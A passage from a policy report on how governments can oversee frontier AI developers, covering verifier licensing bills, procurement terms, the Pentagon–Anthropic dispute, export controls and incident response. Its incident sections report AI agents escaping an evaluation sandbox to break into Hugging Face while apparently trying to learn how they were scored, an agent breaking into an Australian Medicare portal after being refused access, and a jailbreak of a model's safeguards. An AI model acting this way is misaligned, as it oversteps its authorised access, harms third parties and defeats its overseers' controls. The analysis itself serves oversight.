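In a third-party compliance review, an independent organisation checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The reviewer compares the framework with internal records and interviews, and reports where the company departed from it. GovAI's researchers developed frameworks for such reviews in 2025. The reviews could partly make up for the lack of internal audit that SaferAI found in most companies' safety frameworks.

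The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require such a review every year. It would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The auditor would have access to unredacted documents, staff and systems, although the company could require the auditor to read sensitive papers on site without taking notes. The auditor would then report whether the company had substantially complied, describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and assess whether senior staff had the power to carry out the framework.

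The bill would bar the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and ban any payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer could still replace its auditor the year after an unfavorable audit.

Compliance is also a limited test because a company can comply fully with a weak framework. xAI's final framework, for example, gives a reviewer no specific capability thresholds to check. Khan points out that the annual audit in OpenAI's proposal would check whether a developer complied with its framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified.

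### Licensing the verifiers

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with a government licence, judge whether a framework is good enough. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI's director would license and oversee these verifiers, and that large developers would have to retain one. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that verifiers would audit developers every six months, with full access to company records, personnel and systems. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the requirement to retain a verifier would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a verifier could lose its licence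 if it lacked independence or used obsolete methods.

The sponsors later split up the draft, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported, and moved its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act. That bill would give the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would also limit the duty to hire a licensed verifier to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The U.S. House of Representatives text sets out the following process:

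1. An organisation applies with a plan that describes its tests, its methods for keeping them up to date, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors.
2. The Under Secretary grants a licence only after finding that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.
3. A developer hires the verifier for continuing assessment, which covers models in internal use as well as public ones.
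4. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to respond to the recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to judge that response. The Under Secretary receives both the main findings and that judgement within 30 days of the original report.

If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding.

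This process would prevent a developer from keeping a bad report to itself, but the developer would still choose the verifier. The bill leaves the detailed rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding to the Under Secretary. It does give verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved proves insufficiently safe, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

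Lawsuits would put much less pressure on verifiers. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless someone proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The immunity would not seem to cover a smaller break-in during a test, like those in the Irregular tests. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest, qualifications and the secure handling of reports, but the bill does not mention containing a model during a test. The Under Secretary could probably add a containment rule under more general powers.

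Verifiers also could not make a developer follow their advice. Transformer noted this about the earlier draft, and the FRONTIER Act's verification provisions are similar. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to respond to a report, but it could reject the recommendations in its response without breaking the duty to respond.

The plan may still change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that Trahan had outlined a revision but had not released its full text. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so a new majority will decide what happens to the plan.

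### How much expertise does the government still need?

The FRONTIER Act would leave the government with difficult technical work. Before licensing a verifier, officials would have to judge whether its tests can detect a catastrophic risk, and later notice when those tests become obsolete. Developers' duty to hire a verifier would take effect up to a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client. If officials lacked the knowledge to license any, no developer would have to hire one.

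They would also have a lot to read. If five developers were large enough to need a verifier, each would produce two verifier's reports, two responses, four summaries of the risks from internal use and one compliance audit a year at the bill's minimum or default pace. That makes 45 documents a year, or nearly one a week, not counting incident reports or licence applications.

The sponsors of the original draft did not treat private verification as a substitute for public capacity. They proposed $100 million a year for CAISI, along with fees from developers and verifiers, and proposed letting CAISI pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale allows.

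Some of this judgement is political. The FRONTIER Act treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the verifier would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic. Virologists and machine-learning researchers can estimate both sides, but their training does not prepare them to judge how much risk the public should bear. GovAI surveyed experts on risk thresholds and found general agreement that multiple stakeholders should set them.

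Even a technical test result needs interpretation. Luca Righetti of GovAI considered an AI system that enables an additional 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. He estimated that such a system might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which equates to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the estimate and reached similar middle values, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain. An official who received only the 10 percent test result would not know whether it justified a warning, a delay or no action.

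A government could also seek this advice from outside. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels to advise on licences, and a second verifier could check the first one's work. But if the two verifiers disagreed, officials would have to judge whether one had tried harder to elicit the model's abilities or had used a flawed test. AISI's work on Zero Energy suggests a better division of labour. SpecterOps helped build the simulated network, while AISI decided what to test and interpreted the results.

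A government that left the main tests to outside evaluators could check their work with a much smaller team than the 40 or so evaluators in the earlier staffing estimate. On the same assumptions, it could keep one team of four for each of the three risk areas, or 12 people. If they spent half the year on live tests, they could repeat about 18 of the year's 60 tests (20 models in three risk areas), enough to find out whether the outside evaluators were missing anything. They would need their own access to the models. The FRONTIER Act's verification provisions would let officials see the verifiers' reports and supporting materials but would give them no right to test a model themselves, so the team would still depend on voluntary access agreements.

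## Can governments use their own purchasing to hold companies to their pledges?

Public institutes and outside evaluators mostly depend on developers to give them access. A government that buys AI can instead make access a condition of the sale. It can also write a pledge into the contract, which turns a public promise into an obligation to the government. If the supplier breaks the pledge, the government can suspend use, withhold payment or end the contract. But this works only on companies that want the sale, and mostly for the products the government buys. A government can also use the same pressure to make a supplier drop a safety restriction, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic in 2026.

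### Turning one Seoul promise into a contract

Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, the promise to hold back a model that is too risky, leaves the company to set and change the threshold, judge the risk and decide what to show officials. A contract would have to deal with each of these points. In plain words, it might say:

1. The supplier attaches its current safety framework to the contract. If it later loosens a threshold, the old one still applies to models it delivers under the contract, unless the government accepts the change in writing.
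2. Before the award, the supplier hands over its risk assessment for the model, the test results behind it and a description of the safeguards.
3. The supplier delivers a model or a major update only if the remaining risk is below the threshold. The government's testers get the same version, with and without safeguards, at least 30 days earlier.
4. The supplier reports any theft of the model's weights or serious failure of its safeguards within 72 hours, and any change that weakens the safeguards within seven days.
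5. The government may inspect the records behind the assessment and interview the staff who made it.
6. If the government's testers put the risk above the threshold, the government may suspend use at once. If the supplier does not fix the problem in an agreed time, the government may end the contract and recover the cost of switching.

The deadlines match those in current US rules. The sixth term changes the pledge most, because the company's own assessment would no longer be final.

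A contracting officer could confirm that the documents arrived on time, but would need a technical office to judge them. That office would be CAISI in the United States and AISI in the United Kingdom. Under the earlier staffing estimate, a full test takes 12 evaluators 30 days, so the testers would have to reserve full tests for major new models and rely on documents for smaller updates.

A false assurance to a government buyer can also cost a company more than a false public promise. Under the US False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

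### What US agencies require now

The White House budget office set the general rules in two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. Among other things, agencies must protect government data, avoid dependence on one supplier and test AI systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. A third memorandum, from December 2025, deals mainly with political bias in language models, but it also has agencies ask suppliers for documents such as model cards. These rules cover the product and how an agency uses it, and do not refer to the developer's safety framework.

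The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, has written more detailed terms. Its first draft, released in March 2026, would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA dropped that licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause came out on 28 September and took effect on 19 October. GSA plans a formal rulemaking later, so the terms could still change.

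The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run automated tests of the model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and may suspend its use at any time. The clause also overrides the supplier's commercial terms, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that the supplier must give the government a way to oversee the model and a record of the steps it took.

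| What the contractor must report | Deadline | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance | 7 days | A higher risk threshold in the developer's framework |
| A security incident affecting the model that may affect government data | 72 hours, then daily updates | Theft of the model's weights, if government data is safe |
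| A material violation of the clause | 72 hours after learning of it | A breach of the developer's public pledges |

The seven-day notice comes closest to enforcing a safety pledge. An agency would learn if a developer had weakened the safeguards on a model the agency was using, and could stop using the model. But the contractor only has to report the change, and the developer can still make it. The clause does not appear to require a safety framework.

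In March 2026, CAISI and GSA became partners on USAi, a GSA platform where agency staff can try models before buying them. MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks, test models in real federal work and help write checklists for other agencies. Executive Gov adds that CAISI will help agencies measure how a system performs after they start using it. The partnership brings technical skill to the agency that writes the contracts. GSA said it was meant to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely.

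CAISI tests for dangerous capabilities under separate agreements with developers, and Edwards reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The announcements of the partnership do not make such a test a condition of sale. GSA could add that condition fairly easily by requiring developers to give CAISI each version of a frontier model before offering that version for sale.

### British and European buyers

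The UK's main guidelines on buying AI date from 2020, before any of the frontier pledges. A policy note from 2024, since reissued, suggests that public buyers ask bidders whether they use AI to write their bids or deliver the service. In 2025 the UK government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on cooperation in research, public services and security, but these are not purchase contracts and a court could not enforce them.

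Public buyers in the EU can use optional model contract clauses for AI, which procurement specialists updated in March 2025. The clauses follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, and a lighter version covers other systems. They would help a city that buys software for assessing benefit claims, but they do not refer to a developer's own thresholds for biological or cyber risk.

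None of these American, British or European documents appears to require a supplier to keep its frontier safety pledges. An individual contract could still require this without the public knowing, since governments often publish contracts only in part or not at all.

### How much pressure can a buyer apply?

Government sales are small compared with the revenue of the largest developers. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, one of the best-known government purchases of frontier AI, was worth $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had paid all of it in 2025, that would have been about 4% of Anthropic's $4.6 billion revenue that year. A company would not redesign its safety practices for a contract of that size if the change put the rest of its revenue at risk.

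Discounts further weaken the government's leverage. In August 2025 GSA announced deals in which OpenAI and Anthropic charged agencies $1 for a year's use, and Google charged 47 cents. At that price, withholding payment is no threat, and damages of three times the government's loss may be close to nothing. The supplier could still lose future sales, since it presumably offered the discount to win users who would later pay full price. But agencies get used to the product during that year, which makes it harder for them to leave. Free credits, such as those promised to the UK's planned biosecurity laboratory, create the same problem.

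Suppliers can resist purchasing terms, as GSA's negotiations over its clause show. BSA, a trade group for software companies, warned that the draft would limit federal access to the newest AI. GSA then narrowed several terms. The June draft required contractors to report any incident affecting anyone who handled government data, but the final clause covers only incidents that may affect the data itself. GSA also replaced a duty to ensure that models were truthful with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy. Some of these changes removed pointless paperwork, but they also suggest that GSA did not think it could dictate terms.

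The company that signs the contract may also not be the one that made the pledge. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor that builds a product on someone else's model may depend on the developer for news of incidents and changes to the model. The contractor remains responsible to the government even though it does not control the model. If the contract included a safety pledge, the contractor would need a matching agreement with the developer, which a small software firm has little chance of getting from OpenAI or Google.

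Contracting officers would also have to apply technical terms. Under the seven-day rule, someone has to decide whether a change to a model "materially" weakened its guardrails. A supplier could honestly believe it had not, and an officer without access to testers would have no basis for disagreeing.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, it insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic later said in a court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

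In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the language. Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

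The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a model whose maker decides which lawful tasks the model will perform. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said that some of the department's suppliers develop weapons and need the model for that work. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are broader than the two in the court's account.

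Amodei accepted that the military should make operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. But he argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Anthropic also claimed the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

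A customer can reasonably refuse a product that comes with restrictions it does not want. If the Pentagon had only ended its own contract and bought from someone else, there would have been much less to dispute. It had other suppliers. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* describes an agreement with eight vendors for its classified systems. But the designation also made other companies stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

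Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", which did not fit a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. Lin also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's free speech rights. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The law in that case covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but held that its motives were irrelevant. They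 also found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, had caused the exclusion.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces a restriction it dislikes, even a lawful one applied in good faith. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion stands unless the court overturns the ruling, but other federal agencies can still use Claude under the ruling.

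Neither of Anthropic's two limits is part of the Seoul commitments, but the majority's reasoning could apply to safeguards that are. Developers also train models to refuse to help with biological weapons or cyber attacks. The government would still have to show a significant national security risk, which would be hard for a refusal to help with a biological weapon. It would be easier for a cyber safeguard, because the military may want the capability that a developer has promised to restrict.

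The pressure had mixed results. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations but kept the last two after the designation. It says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has tested that estimate. Yet Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A smaller developer that relied on government contracts would have found it harder to refuse.

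The Pentagon depended on Anthropic too. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, and the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. An agency trying to enforce a safety pledge would face the same difficulty, because its threat to suspend a model is less believable if its staff rely on that model every day. So it needs a second supplier and a plan for switching before a dispute begins.

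The designation also shows how a government can apply pressure far beyond its own spending. National Law Review notes that contractors have been asked to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products, and that some may stop using them because the limits of the ban are unclear. A government could do the same for safety by requiring its contractors to use only models from developers that meet their pledges. But GSA left contractors' internal use of AI out of its clause, partly because earlier drafts had drawn complaints that they were too broad.

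### Which promises can a purchase reach?

Purchasing works best for promises about security, incidents and documents. A buyer can ask for confidential evidence of how a company protects its model weights, which was unavailable to the public studies. It can require notice of a theft even if government data is safe. It can also refuse to accept a model until the model card and test results arrive. Under that term, government users would not have received Gemini 2.5 Pro during the weeks when its safety documents were late. A purchasing officer can check most of these terms by looking at a date or a document, and the supplier can meet them without changing what it sells to everyone else.

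A contract has much less effect on models that a company does not offer to the government. A developer could sell agencies an older, well-tested model while releasing a more dangerous one to the public. An agency could try to cover all of a company's models in its contract, but the law may not allow it. The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires contract conditions to relate to what the authority is buying, which rules out conditions about a supplier's general corporate policy.

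Purchasing is even harder to use to influence conduct during training, because training takes place before there is a product to buy. When an OpenAI agent got out of its training environment in September 2026, no government data was reported to be at risk, so GSA's clause would probably not have required a security notice even if it had been in force. A contract could require a supplier to report such incidents for any model it later sells to the government. By the time of the sale, however, the incident might be months old, and the supplier could avoid reporting it by never offering the government that model.

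## What can a government do when it finds a danger or an incident occurs?

A contract lets a government stop using a dangerous model, but others may keep using it. To protect them, officials have to get the finding to someone who can judge how serious it is, and then to someone with the authority to act. Three cases from the summer of 2026 show how this worked, and in all three a company knew about the problem before the government did.

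### From a finding to an action

A finding may come from a government's own testers, the developer, a customer or a victim. Whoever receives it has to check whether it is true, usually by reproducing it, and whether the danger is still active. Officials have time to discuss a flaw in an unreleased model, but not an agent that is attacking a hospital. They then have five main options.

| Option | What it depends on | Example from 2026 | How fast it worked |
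|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice or request | A contact at the developer | Cutting off one company's access to Mythos | Quickly, according to a source close to Anthropic |
| Requested delay | The developer's agreement | GPT-5.6 | Before the release |
| Restricted access | A list of approved users | GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 | Two weeks or less to agree |
| Public warning | Owners of computer systems who can respond | British advice after the Zero Energy test | The same day as the published result |
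| Legal order | A law that fits the case | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Under five hours |

For the first example in the table, Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that US officials suspected a foreign telecommunications company of ties to China and that Anthropic ended the company's access at the officials' request. A government needs no statute to make a private request like this, but the developer can refuse it.

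A government can warn the public without the developer's help. On 22 October, governments and companies took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But a warning also alerts attackers, so officials may have to wait until a fix is ready.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

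On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch days earlier, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

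Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. The government learned of it almost by accident on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. Officials spent around 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came on 12 June without warning and with a 90-minute deadline. The two sides also dispute whether anyone could reach Anthropic's chief executive. An official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls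 on latest AI models*, that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. There would have been less to dispute if each side had named a contact who was always on call.

At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m.

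Lifting the order took much longer. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

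It is doubtful whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the order. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that result, but the government did not publish evidence to contradict it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Without written reasons, the company could not know what it had to fix to get the order lifted.

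The argument was hard to settle because there was no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates jailbreaks by how much more they let an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how little effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A government could adopt such a scale, but its own testers should do the scoring, since a developer has good reason to score its own product's failures leniently.

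### Who made the decision?

Lutnick signed the letter, but several offices were involved. NDTV names Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials on the calls to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence around the president, in which CAISI was only "peripherally involved".

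Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on Jassy's phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, either other officials gave more weight to a different assessment, or CAISI's view changed during those weeks. Outsiders cannot tell which, because in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

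The choice of legal tool caused further trouble. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department has often used these letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They are quick partly because, as Kessler explained, they do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. However, according to the Harvard Law Review, the rule cited in this letter concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of users.

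Lawyers disagreed about whether that was enough. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, while Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the letter's legal basis very shaky. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that export rules also fit the danger badly, because they are meant for goods and information that cross borders, whereas a frontier model can stay on American computers while people abroad use it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, objected that the order cut off allied governments just when they needed the model for cyber defence. The order also left comparable OpenAI models on sale.

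### The delay of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that, before the model's release, the national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of approved partners. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, so he discussed it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June.

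OpenAI started a limited preview with about 20 partners on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, describe a simple procedure in which the company sent names and the government gave feedback. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

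CAISI's work seems to have mattered more here than Transformer's account suggests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) links the wider release to CAISI's additional testing and to meetings with officials. But according to Quartz (2026), Altman named Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross as the people involved in the approval. It makes sense for testers to supply the evidence and senior officials to decide, but OpenAI, or a rival with a similar model, had no published standard showing which result would lead to which decision.

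The White House said it had approved nothing, and an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted", because Trump's June order bars mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had little reason to test that claim, since Anthropic had lost its best models in an evening two weeks earlier. Kessler made the same connection in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread. A request backed by such a tool is faster than a negotiation and more flexible than an order, but a company that thinks the request is unfair has no ruling to appeal.

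OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the critical cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, so its pledge did not require a delay. The government acted on its own view of the danger, and could do so only because it had seen the model before the public did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. It moved to contain them that day and told the public on 21 July.

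For those few days, the victim knew about the attack and the developer had the records that explained it, but nobody had connected the two. A public body that received reports from both could have done so. Within hours of such a disclosure, it might ask every large developer whether it had been running agents with internet access and whether those agents' records matched the attack. It would need a list of people to call at each company and staff who can read the victim's logs.

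METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, alongside reports from OpenAI and Redwood, another research group. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Officials could not have learned this from Hugging Face's servers, because the evidence was in the agents' messages and reasoning, which OpenAI held.

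The best-documented public response came from Congress. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Jay Obernolte used it at a hearing to argue for a stronger CAISI, according to FedScoop. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. Neither the hearing nor the investigation could have contained an attack in progress. Federal agencies may have done more in private, but the detailed public accounts came from OpenAI and two private research groups. If OpenAI had refused to give those groups its records, a government with no legal power to demand them would have had to rely on the company's account.

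### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for other misbehaviour and found an earlier break-in. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics, where it read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

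| Stage | Dates in Australia | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Staff notice the email | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | Just over 4 days |
| OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 15 to 22 September | 7 days |
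| The prime minister tells the public | 22 to 24 September | 2 days |

The government was responsible for less than six of the 88 days between the break-in and the portal's closure. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". An unfinished investigation justifies leaving details out of the first report, but it doesn't justify delaying that report. Under a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to alert Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did, and could have sent the details afterwards.

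But the notice also went to the wrong place. At 2:42 a.m., OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and described a "security vulnerability". Services Australia's cyber operations centre is staffed around the clock, but the message did not reach it. A dedicated address and a short form would have helped. The form could ask whether a model acted without authorisation, which systems it touched, whether it has stopped, and who at the company can answer questions that night.

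Services Australia rated the incident as low in impact. It told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September. The rating was fair by usual cybersecurity standards because the data was not very sensitive. To an AI specialist, it mattered more that an agent with an ordinary research task had broken in after being refused access. The same behaviour on a hospital's network could have been disastrous. A severity rating for AI incidents therefore has to reflect how the model behaved as well as the harm it caused.

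Officials also had trouble establishing the facts. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* reports that they had no clear understanding of the agent's actions until the briefing on 22 September. Services Australia could check OpenAI's account against its own logs, but the agent's instructions and reasoning were on OpenAI's computers. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the agent's contact with three other public websites appeared "entirely normal". One of those websites belonged to the health agency that, according to the later documents, held the non-public data the agent first tried to reach.

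The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents and whether OpenAI might have committed an offence. It can investigate a possible crime under existing computer intrusion law, but that law is a poor way to get early warnings because a company that expects prosecution may let its lawyers delay the first notice.

### Which capacities were present?

| Capacity | Fable and Mythos | Hugging Face | Medicare |
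|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channel with a deadline | No; officials heard on an unrelated call | None evident; the victim went public first | No; OpenAI used a public mailbox |
| Duty officer who can read a technical report | CAISI had the skill, but reportedly little influence | Private groups published the analysis six weeks later | Staff were on duty, but the email did not reach them |
| Prearranged authority | An export rule written for another purpose | OpenAI contained its own agents | The agency could close its own portal |
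| Contact with cyber agencies | Yes, at a senior level | Little public information | Yes, after five days |
| Power to obtain logs | Not tested; Anthropic cooperated | Not tested; OpenAI shared records with outsiders | Not tested; OpenAI offered evidence |

The US government had authority and the attention of senior officials but no agreed way to judge severity, so it acted within a day on a finding that may have been minor. More legal power would not have made that decision better informed. The Australian government had competent technical staff but learned of the problem too late, and more testers would not have made OpenAI's email arrive sooner.

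The companies have since promised to fill some of these gaps. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would inform the government of any malicious activity. Anthropic has also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to monitor reports of them around the clock. In September OpenAI announced deadlines for disclosing incidents to the public. An Australian official summarised these as six business days for incidents that were "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. OpenAI apparently decides which category applies. These pledges are also voluntary, so a government would have to check them in the same way as the older ones.

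### How far do aviation and cybersecurity rules apply?

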